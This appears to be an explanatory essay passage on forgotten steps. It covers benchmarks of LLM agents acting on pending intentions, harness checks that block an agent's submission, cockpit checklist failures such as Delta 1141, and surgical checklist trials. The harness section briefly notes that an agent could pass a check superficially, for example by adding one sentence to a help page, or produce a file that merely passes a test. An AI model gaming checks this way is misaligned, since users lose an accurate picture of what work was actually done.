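They score agents with a measure called F1, which penalises both missing a due action and choosing one that isn't due:

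F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of due actions the agent selected, FP (false positives) is the number of actions it selected that weren't due, and FN (false negatives) is the number of due actions it missed. Suppose three actions are due. An agent that selects two of them and nothing else scores 4/5, or 80 percent. An agent that selects one due action and one irrelevant action scores 2/5, or 40 percent. An agent that selects the whole menu would catch every due action but score poorly.

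Liu and Gabriel ran eight models through the same simulated week, once in each of several setups. In one, the agent kept a to-do ledger of up to five pending tasks, which it rewrote at every step. In others, it received nudges to check its sources of information, which it could either choose to switch on or received automatically every hour or half-hour of simulated time. In another, three sub-agents suggested what to check and do, and a coordinator decided.

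| Setup | Average F1 | Due actions selected, out of 648 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 358 | 199 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 358 | 134 |
| Optional nudges | 65.1% | 398 | 178 |
| Automatic nudges every hour | 56.6% | 378 | 422 |
| Automatic nudges every half-hour | 57.8% | 394 | 489 |
| Three sub-agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 274 | 273 |

The abstract gives 65.1 percent as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but the detailed results show that this is the average over all eight models with optional nudges. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 percent in that setup.

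The number of due actions selected can be calculated from the false positives and the F1 score for all eight runs combined. Agents with a ledger selected exactly as many due actions as the plain agents, so the ledger didn't reduce omissions. Their scores rose only because they made a third fewer false positives. The half-hourly nudges reduced omissions by almost as much as the optional ones, but the agents' F1 score fell because they also selected 290 more actions that weren't due. For a user who cares mainly about omissions and can easily undo an unnecessary action, the half-hourly nudges would be an improvement on the plain agent.

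These nudges were poor reminders by Reason's criteria. Each one could list sources worth checking, but it didn't name a task, and it came at fixed intervals whether or not anything was due. Reminders that people set for their own intentions seem to work better. In *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions* (2025), people who had to remember to act after delays of 10 to 30 seconds had fewer misses and fewer false alarms when they could set reminders. The increase in false positives in *PM-Bench* is therefore evidence against frequent, unspecific nudges, but only weak evidence about reminders in general. Some false positives may also come from the instruction to agents, "If you are unsure, you may still act."

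The ledger held only five items, and agents had to identify each by its number on the current menu. The numbers changed every day, so an entry from Monday could point to a different action on Tuesday. This may be why agents with a ledger completed 37.5 percent of tasks that carried over from one day to another, compared with 44.6 percent for plain agents. But there were only seven such tasks in a week, and the difference is four tasks across all eight runs.

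Optional nudges have the highest average, but about three quarters of their total gain over the plain agent comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0 to 71.9 percent. Without that model, the averages are 62.6 percent for the plain agent, 64.1 for optional nudges and 65.0 for the ledger. Three of the eight models did worse with optional nudges. Each model attempted each setup only once, on a single simulated week, so these results can't show whether optional nudges or the ledger works better.

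More checking didn't reliably lead to better action either. The teams of sub-agents checked their sources 1,661 times, against 106 for the plain agents, but selected far fewer due actions. Replacing the coordinator with a majority vote among the sub-agents lowered the average further, to 37.2 percent. Agents nudged every half hour completed 60.4 percent of tasks that required checking the clock but only 15.8 percent of those that required checking something else. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked at the library's messages, and nothing in the scene prompted it to.

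### Keeping an intention until it is due

In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (November 2026), Yuanchen Bei and colleagues reported much larger gains on the same simulated week. Their method stores each intention with its goal, any condition for acting on it, whether it recurs, and references to the messages it came from. When something new happens, the system selects the stored intentions that might be affected and decides for each whether to act, wait or look up a missing fact. It removes an intention when someone withdraws it or once the agent has taken a one-time action.

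One task was to call an insurance desk at a set time. Before that time, messages on related subjects arrived, and then the user cancelled the call. An agent using the new method waited, removed the intention after the cancellation and did nothing when the original time came. With A-Mem, a system that stores linked notes and retrieves relevant ones, the agent proposed the call too early and proposed it again after the cancellation. It retrieved the right memory both times but treated its relevance as a sign that the call was due.

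The table compares the method's results with those of three alternatives, averaged over five models. In RWM, a second agent watches the work and decides when to remind the first.

| Memory system | Average F1 | Tasks completed on time | False alarms per simulated week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 42% | 25 |
| Retrieval of related text | 56.4% | 54% | 30 |
| RWM | 69.5% | 60% | 9 |
| Bei and colleagues' method | 73.2% | 64% | 6 |

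Retrieving related text helped agents complete more tasks but also caused more false alarms, much like the automatic nudges. The other two systems reduced both kinds of error. RWM's result suggests that reminders can work well for agents if something chooses when to give them. The five models differ from Liu and Gabriel's eight, so the 73.2 percent isn't directly comparable with the 65.1 percent for optional nudges.

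The new method's advantage over competing systems is less certain than its advantage over using no memory. For two of the five models, the method also learned from the benchmark's feedback at the end of each simulated day, which the competing systems never received. In repeated runs on three models, it beat the best competing system by 3.9 points with this feedback and by 1.9 points without it.

Bei and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When it discarded stored intentions at every new event, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 2.2 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.9. Both models had gained more than 20 points from the full system, so most of the improvement didn't depend on keeping intentions in the store. Haiku lost 8.5 points when the system used the latest messages instead of those linked to each intention.

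The likely reason is that the test gives the agent a menu that names the steps it has to remember. With "Take antibiotic at breakfast" on the menu, the agent only has to judge whether the time has come, and the new method makes it judge more carefully. Users' requests to coding agents seldom include such a menu. *PM-Bench* is a good test of timing, but it probably understates how much a stored list of intentions helps when nothing else in the context names the missing step.

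### Which requirements can block an agent's submission

Detecting the moment before an error is much easier with an agent than with a person. Ratwani and Trafton needed an eye tracker, but an agent often has to call a tool, such as "finish" in *Omni-Workspace*, to submit its work. A harness could run checks at that point and block the submission if any failed. The refusal would also be a good reminder, since it could name the missing requirement just when the agent needs to act on it.

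This approach suits some requirements in the shop owner's request for downloadable invoices, from the section on which steps people leave out, better than others.

| Requirement | Check that could block submission | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Download button on the website | A test clicks the button and receives a file | An invoice with the wrong amounts |
| Same button in the mobile app | The same test runs in the app | A button that is too small to use on some phones |
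| Day before month in dates | A test reads the date on a sample invoice | A second date further down the page |
| Updated help page | The file has changed since the job began | Instructions that are wrong or incomplete |
| Test invoices deleted | A database search finds none | Test invoices that the agent didn't label as such |

Deleting the test invoices looked like the most easily forgotten requirement when scored by Reason's features, but it is among the easiest to enforce. A check can block submission until the invoices are deleted. This also removes one reason for forgetting the deletion, because the job no longer looks finished while the invoices remain.

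The help page is harder to check, because a program can detect that the file has changed but can't easily determine whether a customer would understand the new text. An agent could pass by adding one sentence, just as an Org user can mark a subtask as done without doing it. Requirements such as "keep the tone friendly" or "make the report useful to the board" have no simple test. A person or another model can judge whether they have been met, but that judgment may be wrong, which makes the block less reliable.

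Some requirements need a block earlier in the job. If the owner wants to approve any email to customers, a check at submission comes too late, because the agent may have already sent it. The harness has to block the email tool until the owner has approved the email. Rasa, a company that makes software for conversational agents, documents a similar procedure for replacing bank cards. The software ensures that the agent checks a customer's eligibility before the customer chooses a card, and it treats the choice as complete only when the system has recorded the chosen card. The language model still chooses the wording of the conversation. Rasa's documentation explains how to build such a procedure but doesn't measure how many omissions it prevents.

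A block can enforce only the requirements that someone has turned into checks. If the agent writes the checks itself and overlooks the mobile app when it reads the request, both the checks and the work will omit the app. Participants in the prescribing experiment did worse when a usually helpful system stayed silent, which suggests that a user who sees that a submission has passed every check may look less carefully for anything the checks don't cover.

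A harness that blocks the next step should also let the agent submit incomplete work, with the unmet requirement marked as not done and a reason attached, so that the user knows about the omission. A harness that accepted only complete work would have left the two *DRAFT-Bench* systems stuck when they couldn't make a revision, or rewarded them for producing a file that merely passed the test.

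## Cockpit checklists: how they work and how they fail

A cockpit checklist is a series of reminders in a fixed order. It is weaker than a forcing function because an airplane can take off even if no one has read the list. How well the checklist protects a flight therefore depends on how pilots use it.

US regulations require airlines to give crews a checklist designed so that a pilot "will not need to rely upon his memory" for the items on it. The regulations leave almost everything else to the airline and the government inspector who approves the list. After the 1987 crash at Detroit, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami told investigators that he knew of no human-factors research on how to design a checklist. Degani and Wiener (1990) tried to provide that research in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. They studied the "normal" checklist, which crews use on routine flights and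 not in emergencies. They observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines.

### Two ways to use the same list

In the first method, pilots set up the airplane from memory, moving across the panels in a practised order called a flow. Then they use the checklist to check the setup. One pilot reads an item aloud, such as "Flaps" (the challenge), both look at the control or its indicator, and the other pilot states what it shows (the response). In the second method, pilots set up the airplane as they go through the checklist. One pilot reads each item, and the other sets it and says so.

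Reading each step and then doing it demands less of memory, because the list prompts the crew when each step is due. But if an interruption makes the crew skip a line, the control stays as it was, and no later check will reveal the omission. Setting up from memory and then verifying against the list gives the crew two chances to catch every listed step. In terms of Reason's four stages, reading and doing protects against losses in storage, while verifying afterwards is a form of monitoring, which can also reveal steps that a pilot never planned or failed to carry out. Most airlines in Degani and Wiener's study preferred to verify afterwards or combined the methods.

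Suppose pilots miss one step in 100 during the flow, then overlook one in 100 of those missed steps when they verify. If the two errors are independent, one step in 10,000 stays undone, compared with one in 100 for a crew that reads each item and then does it. But if whatever caused the first error also causes the second, the rate could be close to one in 100 for both methods.

A checklist gives pilots a second chance to catch a missed step only if that step is on the list, and airlines disagree about which steps belong there. Degani and Wiener found that one airline's checklist for the Boeing 757 had 50 items between engine start and takeoff, while another's had 13 for the same airplane. Boeing recommended listing only steps whose omission would directly harm the flight, and leaving out anything the airplane's computer already reports. With a short list, pilots rely more on their flow and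 on the computer. They may stop taking a long list seriously, especially if they fly short routes and go through it up to ten times a day. Lists also tend to grow, because adding an item is an easy way for managers to show that they have dealt with a problem.

### What the design rules are for

Degani and Wiener's recommendations address different ways of losing a step.

| Design rule | Cause of omission it addresses |
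|---|---|
| Put the most critical items first | Interruptions, which become more likely as the list goes on |
| Divide a long list into short groups | Losing one's place |
| Follow the layout of the panels | Isolated steps, which nothing in the preceding step brings to mind |
| Ask for each item when the crew can complete it | Deferred steps, which the crew must remember later |
| State the actual setting, not just "set" or "checked" | Answering from habit |
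| Repeat one or two critical items before takeoff | Changes of plan after the first check |
| Make "checklist complete" the last written item | Stopping early without noticing |

The first rule can conflict with the others, and Degani and Wiener usually give it priority. A captain tends to call for a checklist at a quiet moment, so the crew will probably complete the first item. A radio call or a question from the cabin is more likely to interrupt later items. For the same reason, Degani and Wiener want crews to finish the taxi checklist close to the gate and well away from the runway.

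An ordinary paper list doesn't show which items the crew has finished, so after an interruption they have to remember where they stopped. Some pilots keep a thumb on the current line. One airline told crews to restart the list from the top, which is reasonable only if the list is short. Other airlines required pilots to announce that they were pausing, but most of the pilots interviewed said they rarely did.

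In 1983, a knob came off the autopilot during a Republic Airlines takeoff and distracted both pilots, and the captain called for the climb checklist out of its normal order. The first officer paused partway through because he thought the captain wanted to keep the flaps out during a turn, and a radio call interrupted him. He later said he might have left the center tank's fuel pumps off. Both engines stopped at 35,000 feet. The wing tanks were empty, but the center tank had plenty of fuel. The crew switched on all the pumps during the emergency descent, and the engines restarted at 12,200 feet.

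A checklist item that comes too early can cause an omission even without an interruption. One crew at Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived, so they continued the list, intending to return to it. About ten minutes after takeoff, the second officer noticed that nobody had refueled the airplane. According to the incident report, fuel was not yet on board at that point in the checklist in about 75 percent of the airline's departures from Denver. A crew following this checklist there would usually have to defer the item and remember it later without a cue.

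When a pilot calls the checklist complete, both pilots know they can turn to something else. On the flights Degani and Wiener observed, pilots often omitted or mumbled this call when it wasn't written on the list. The call is a kind of postcompletion step because it comes after the checking is done, and writing it on the list gives pilots a cue to make it.

Stating the actual setting makes it harder to answer without looking, but it doesn't help if both pilots expect the wrong setting. On a hot day with a heavy airplane, one crew worked out that they needed flaps at 5 degrees instead of the usual 1, and both pilots acknowledged this. Out of habit, they then set the flaps to 1 and confirmed "flaps 1" on the checklist. One of them noticed the error only halfway through the takeoff run.

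### Delta Flight 1141

On August 31, 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 carrying 108 people was waiting to leave Dallas-Fort Worth for Salt Lake City. According to the NTSB's *Delta Air Lines, Inc. Boeing 727-232, N473DA, Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport, Texas* (1989), the captain shut down one of the three engines to save fuel during the delay. The cockpit voice recorder picked up more than ten minutes of casual conversation, some of it with a visiting flight attendant.

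When the flight was fourth in line, the captain ordered the engine restarted. The flaps item was in the final part of Delta's taxi checklist, which crews were supposed to complete after a delayed engine start. Less than a minute after the restart, the controller sent the flight onto the runway ahead of the airplanes waiting in front of it. Degani and Wiener quote the Board's conclusion that the crew apparently hurried to finish the checklist so as not to delay traffic.

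The second officer read out "Flaps," and the first officer answered, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light." This was the right answer for that takeoff, and it should have meant that both flap indicators showed 15 degrees and a green light showed the slats were out. But the answer came less than a second after the challenge, which left little time to look. Investigators found the flap control mechanism in the "up" position in the wreckage and heard nothing on the cockpit recording that sounded like the lever moving.

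The airplane also had a horn to warn of this error. It should have sounded when the pilots increased power with the flaps at less than 5 degrees, but the crew reported not hearing it. At an inspection 20 days earlier, the horn had been "weak and intermittent," and mechanics had replaced the unit that produced the sound. The old unit worked on a test bench after they cleaned its contacts, so the fault may have been elsewhere in the circuit.

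The crew had one more, much less obvious cue. The 727 had a system that shut off the air conditioning if an engine lost power during takeoff, and a green light showed when this system was ready. The light came on only if the inboard flaps were out, but it could also stay off for other reasons, so it was a poor reminder to set the flaps. The second officer noticed that it stayed off but didn't tell the captain, because they didn't need the system on that flight.

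The airplane began to roll violently just after it left the ground. It hit an antenna installation about 1,000 feet beyond the runway, crashed and caught fire. Fourteen people died. The captain said afterwards that everything had seemed routine until the nose came up. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that Delta later conceded its crew had not set the flaps and slats.

The NTSB gave two probable causes: inadequate discipline by the captain and first officer, and the failure of the alarm. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for weak oversight and Delta for being slow to revise its procedures, checklists and training after rapid growth and a merger.

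The conversation probably made the crew less attentive, but poor discipline doesn't fully explain the first officer's answer. He made a completion claim, a statement that the work was done, and may well have believed it. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed had at some point looked at a wrongly set control, seen it as correct, and answered accordingly. They also said that checklists often became a "sing-song" routine, with answers given from memory.

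### The same omission in 1987 and 2008

The Northwest crew at Detroit in 1987 made the same omission, and according to AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, nobody established why their alarm failed. But the two crews made different checklist errors. The NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) found that the Northwest crew never carried out the taxi checklist, so nobody read out "Flaps."

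Degani and Wiener describe how this could happen. Northwest's pilots usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to move. By the time this crew had dealt with their interruptions, the airplane had left the part of the airport where pilots normally thought of the checklist. The captain was supposed to call for each list, and the first officer was supposed to ask if he didn't, but neither did so after the engines started. Pilots need a separate reminder to begin a checklist before it can help them remember its steps.

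In 2008, Spanair Flight 5022 crashed after another crew tried to take off without setting the flaps. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) cites this accident as a reason to study how crews use checklists in everyday flying.

They also describe a 2005 accident in which pilots misunderstood an alarm that worked. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the pressurisation of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 on manual. The pilots didn't notice during their preparations or when they ran the checklists before engine start and after takeoff. As the airplane climbed, an alarm warned them of low cabin pressure. They apparently mistook it for the takeoff alarm, which makes the same sound on this airplane. Both pilots lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died when the airplane ran out of fuel.

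### Sixty ordinary flights

Accidents show how checklists fail, but not how often pilots misuse them without harm. To find out, Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, sat in the cockpit on 60 routine flights at three airlines. He recorded every difference he could see between what the crew did and the written procedures, however minor. He and Dismukes call these "deviations" rather than errors because some were sensible, as when a pilot makes a routine callout late because he is listening to a controller, which matters more.

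Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. The last column shows the number that a crew member or someone else caught and corrected.

| Deviation | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Checklist use** | **194** | **28 (14%)** |
| Skipped the flow and used the list to read and do | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Omitted an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
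| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Failed to start the list | 13 | 10 |
| **Monitoring** | **391** | **22 (6%)** |
| Made a required callout late or not at all | 211 | 12 |
| Omitted a verification | 113 | 1 |
| Did not watch the aircraft's state or position | 67 | 9 |
| **Other procedures** | **314** | **111 (35%)** |
| **Total** | **899** | **161 (18%)** |

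The 18 percent figure probably understates how well crews catch errors. The deviations include 137 late or missing "1,000 feet to go" callouts, which a pilot has only a few seconds to make. Once the callout is late, correcting it is no use, and an automatic chime then gives much the same warning. Crews did better with errors that could directly affect the flight. They wrongly set or failed to set a system 62 times, and someone caught 32 of these errors. The other 30 went uncaught, even though two pilots and several checklists were supposed to prevent such errors.

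Others seem to have noticed deviations more easily when they left a visible gap. Someone caught 10 of the 13 failures to start a checklist, perhaps because the other pilot was expecting the checklist, but only one of the 113 omitted verifications was caught. If a setting is already correct, the cockpit looks the same whether or not the pilot verifies it.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found no visible effect in 89 percent of cases. About 9 percent led to an undesirable condition, such as a wrongly set system or the wrong airspeed. Crews also had a great many opportunities for error. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could deviate on each in several ways. Crews averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, so Dismukes and Berman are probably right that the rate was under 1 percent per opportunity.

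Some crews made many more checklist deviations than others. On 31 flights there were two or fewer, while the other 29 had between 3 and 13. Crews that deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that lasting habits play a part. But Berman was the only observer and knew some of the airplanes better than others, so part of the difference could come from what he noticed.

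### Why pilots look and don't see

Berman could see where a pilot's head was pointing but not what the pilot was thinking, so Dismukes and Berman describe their explanations as "somewhat speculative," though plausible.

Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, call one kind of checklist failure "looking without seeing." A pilot who has found a switch in the right position on thousands of flights may see it there when it isn't. In one example, a captain looked straight at a switch and answered "On" when it was off. Another captain answered from expectation without checking. He said the doors were closed while looking into his flight bag, but a cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake.

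Pilots may also answer from a memory of having set the control moments earlier, but they can confuse this flight with previous ones, as the captain at LaGuardia may have done with the pitot heat. The more often they have performed a step correctly, the more such memories they have to confuse.

Interruptions and deferred items accounted for some omissions, but in many cases Berman saw nothing disturb the crew. Practice alone may explain those omissions. Crews run through a familiar checklist quickly and automatically, and reading each line deliberately feels slow, particularly when the flight is late. But Dismukes and Berman didn't find more deviations on late flights, so time pressure may matter less than expected, or may also affect flights that are on schedule.

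The checklist may not be independent of the flow. At one airline, only a few of the 737s needed a certain pressurisation setting after engine start. On one of those few, the first officer left it out, perhaps because he was following the routine for the others. Two later checklists covered the same panel, and the pilots missed the error both times. If crews overlook half of the steps missed in the flow, as the figures for wrongly set systems roughly suggest, the checklist reduces missed steps from one in 100 to one in 200, rather than to the one in 10,000 expected if it independently missed one in 100.

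One pilot pointed at each item as he answered. Pointing slows the pilot down and draws the other pilot's attention to the same place. Dismukes and Berman recommend the technique but didn't test whether it reduces errors. A second pilot also misses many deviations. First officers caught 12 percent of the deviations that captains made while flying, and captains caught 28 percent of those by first officers. The difference depends partly on how people check and challenge each other's work.

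### The nuclear industry's estimates

Many engineers who assess nuclear power plant safety have used Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to estimate how often operators omit a step. According to Degani and Wiener, the handbook puts the chance of an error at 1% per item for a checklist with no place to mark items as done, and at 0.3% for a checklist that has one.

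The chance of omitting at least one item grows quickly with the length of the list. If *p* is the chance of omitting each item, *n* is the number of items, and the omissions are independent, then:

chance of at least one omission = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Items on the list | Without check-off (*p* = 0.01) | With check-off (*p* = 0.003) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| 76 | 53% | 20% |

The second row uses the length of the longest list Degani and Wiener mention, which some crews had to complete before their first flight of the day. The calculation uses the same *p* for both lengths. But according to the handbook, people may be more likely to overlook any given item on a longer list, so the true difference between short and long lists could be greater.

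These figures are useful for comparing designs, but they don't measure what pilots do. Many of the handbook's values are based on expert judgement, and they concern power-plant operators following written procedures. The omissions also may not be independent. One interruption could make someone skip several lines together, so fewer lists would have an omission than the formula predicts, but each of those lists would be missing more steps.

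Check-off also works only if people mark each step as they do it. Swain and Guttmann found that some operators carried out several steps and then ticked them all at once. These ticks record what the operator remembers doing, so they can be wrong for the same reason as the first officer's answer at Dallas.

### How much safety comes from the checklist?

The Dallas and Detroit accidents support only the limited claim that a checklist, done properly, can catch a skipped step. In each case, the checklist included the step that the crew had left out, and a proper look at the flap indicators would have shown the problem in time. Observers have also seen checklists catch errors directly. On one of Berman's flights, the captain forgot to tune a navigation radio for landing, and the crew found the error when they reached that item on the approach checklist.

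But neither kind of evidence shows how many accidents checklists prevent. Investigators who look closely at checklist use after a crash often find a deviation, and they would often find one after a safe landing too, since about two thirds of the flights in Berman's study had at least one. A deviation unrelated to the missing step is weak evidence about the cause of an accident.

The long-term safety record can't settle the question either, because airlines introduced checklists together with alarms, simulator training and standard procedures, and these measures affect one another. A pilot who knows that a checklist is coming may do the flow less carefully or skip it, as happened 48 times on Berman's flights. An airline with a good alarm may remove the corresponding item from its checklist. Even with complete figures, comparing accident rates before and after such changes would not isolate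 the effect of the checklist.

Degani and Wiener describe two experiments by Rouse and colleagues that compared computer checklists with paper ones. In the first, people made fewer errors and worked faster with a computer that dimmed each finished item than with a paper list. In the second, in a flight simulator, the computer could also sense whether a pilot had completed an item. Pilots again made fewer errors than with paper, but they were slower. These results support marking finished items, but they can't show how much better either kind of checklist is than no checklist.

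Dismukes and Berman point out that checklists have developed largely by trial and error, and few studies have tested the assumptions behind their design. Airlines can't withhold checklists on passenger flights to measure their effect, but researchers could do so in a simulator. They could give every crew the same training and alarms, leave one control wrongly set, randomly assign crews to fly with or without a checklist, and count how many in each group noticed the error. Hospitals adopted checklists more recently, and controlled trials there have come closer to this kind of comparison.

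## Surgical checklists: what the trials found

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. Teams prepare the patient and operate as usual, but stop at three points to go through part of the list aloud. For many items, the team confirms that someone has already done a step, much as pilots read a cockpit checklist after setting up the airplane from memory. For other items, team members introduce themselves and tell each other what problems they expect.

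| Pause | Who takes part | Items that can reveal a missed step | Items that share information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | At least a nurse and an anaesthetist | Surgical site marked; pulse oximeter (which measures oxygen in the blood) working; airway assessed | Known allergies |
| Time out, before the first cut | The whole team | Patient, site and procedure confirmed; antibiotics given in the past hour if needed; scans on display | Names and roles; what the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses are concerned about |
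| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, surgeon and anaesthetist | Sponges, needles and instruments counted; specimen labelled | Equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

Some checklist items both share information and prevent omissions. A surgeon who says that she expects heavy bleeding informs her colleagues, and may also remind someone that the patient needs a second intravenous line. If patients do better after a hospital adopts the checklist, it is therefore hard to tell whether teams left out fewer steps or worked together better in ways that have little to do with omissions.

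### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 percent of patients (roughly 56) to 0.8 percent (roughly 32). The share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

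They also recorded whether teams carried out six safety steps, including the airway assessment, the antibiotics and the sponge count. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34.2 percent before the checklist to 56.7 percent afterwards, but more than four in ten still went without at least one.

Across the individual hospitals, larger improvements on the six steps did not go with larger drops in complications. This suggests that the checklist did not protect patients mainly by preventing these omissions.

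| Hospital | All six steps done | Antibiotics given correctly | Patients with a complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 → 94.2% | 98.1 → 96.9% | 11.6 → 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6 → 55.3% | 56.9 → 76.9% | 7.8 → 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8 → 51.0% | 83.8 → 87.7% | 13.5 → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1 → 63.7% | 80.0 → 81.8% | 7.5 → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0 → 0.0% | 29.8 → 96.2% | 21.4 → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4 → 18.1% | 25.4 → 50.6% | 10.1 → 9.7% |
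| 7 | 46.7 → 92.1% | 42.5 → 91.7% | 12.4 → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0 → 51.7% | 18.2 → 77.6% | 6.1 → 3.6% |

Hospital 1 was already doing nearly all of the six measured steps before it introduced the checklist, yet its complications fell by about 40 percent. Something else must have changed there, perhaps communication, an unmeasured step, or something unrelated to the checklist.

Hospital 5 provides the strongest evidence for the role of omissions. Its score for all six steps stayed at zero because teams hardly ever recorded an airway assessment, but far more of its patients got their antibiotics on time, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Reminders may not fully explain the improvement, however. To adopt the checklist, three of the eight hospitals had to change where they gave antibiotics, and Haynes and colleagues note that delays were common when staff gave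 them on the ward instead of in the operating room.

The study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the fall in deaths. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this. People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The results held up after adjusting for whether a data collector was in the room, but staff could know about the project without seeing one.

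### Why Ontario found so little

Ontario provided a much larger test. In July 2010 the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for patient differences, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

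In Ontario, the odds of dying fell by an estimated 9 percent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. A benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where the death rate nearly halved, is therefore very unlikely there. A smaller benefit is still possible and would matter. A fall of 0.06 percentage points, if real, means about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations.

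Many Ontario teams may not have really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted these figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with patients before the change, the odds of dying were 77 percent lower for patients whose teams fully completed the checklist and 57 percent higher for those whose teams didn't use it at all.

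The Dutch figures are not strong evidence for using the list properly. A list that nobody read is unlikely to have harmed anyone, so the second figure suggests that the groups of patients differed to begin with. Teams may well skip the list most often when a patient is in immediate danger.

Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, so they had less to gain in absolute terms. A fifth of their operations were on eyes, and about 61 percent were day surgery, compared with less than 10 percent in the eight hospitals. But low risk can't explain why the proportional fall in deaths was so small. Ontario's emergency patients were three times as likely to die as the average patient in the eight hospitals, yet their death rate fell only from 4.51 to 4.12 percent, about the same proportion as for everyone else.

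Surgery tends to get safer over time, so a before-and-after comparison will usually make a checklist look better than it is. This is a reason to be a little more doubtful about the result from the eight hospitals, but it doesn't explain the disappointing result in Ontario either.

A more promising explanation is that the eight hospitals received much more than a checklist. Each had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and each identified deficiencies in its own practice before introducing the checklist. The lead researchers visited every site. Ontario required no formal team training, and although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran a special programme to introduce the checklist, the programmes varied. Urbach and colleagues point out that the other studies that found large effects had either trained teams extensively or used a much longer set of checklists covering the patient's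 whole stay.

Some people involved in the original WHO study rejected the Ontario findings in a response published by Longwoods, objecting to the method and worrying that the paper would harm patients. They knew the checklist well, but they had also spent years promoting it. Their argument is harder to assess because the Ontario study didn't count missed steps. Nobody can tell whether teams there kept omitting the same steps or stopped omitting them without much benefit to patients.

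### Drawing lots in Norway

Urbach and colleagues complained that nobody had tested a surgical checklist in a randomised trial. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues soon reported one from two Norwegian hospitals in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They randomised the order in which five surgical specialties adopted the checklist, a few weeks apart. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, some specialties have the checklist while others are still waiting, which helps to separate its effect from general changes over time. Withholding the checklist from half the patients would have been difficult because the same staff would have treated both groups.

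Complications fell from 19.9 percent of operations before the checklist to 12.4 percent afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that difference could be due to chance. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at the smaller hospital, from 1.9 to 0.2 percent, while the rate barely changed at the larger one.

The abstract gives a lower complication rate after the change, 11.5 percent, because it counts only the 2,263 operations in which teams went through all three parts of the checklist. It leaves out 820 in which they used some of it or none. Given the overall rate of 12.4 percent, the rate in those 820 operations was about 15 percent. As in the Dutch data, teams may have completed the checklist more often for patients who were going to do well anyway. The 12.4 percent figure is fairer because it includes all the operations.

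The adjusted analysis also leaves out those 820 operations. Adjustment matters because the mix of surgery changed, with orthopaedic operations rising from a third of the total to more than half. With only five specialties randomised, chance could also leave important differences between those that started early and those that started late. Still, a fall of more than a third in complications is large, and this is better evidence for the checklist than any simple before-and-after study.

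Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) went back to one of the hospitals to find out why patients had done better, in *Causal analysis of World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist implementation quality*. The share of patients who got antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5 to 63.1 percent, and the share who got none fell from 33.0 to 27.1 percent. Use of warming blankets rose from 35.3 to 42.4 percent. Surgical infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 percent.

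The change in antibiotics seems too small to explain the fall in infections. Before the checklist, 45.5 percent of patients didn't have antibiotics in time for the first cut, compared with 36.9 percent afterwards. Even if every infection had occurred in patients without timely antibiotics, and their risk had stayed the same, infections would have fallen only to about 6.0 percent. The warming blankets, better teamwork or unrecorded changes may have helped. Some of these patients didn't need antibiotics, so the percentages overstate omissions.

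### Counting the missed steps

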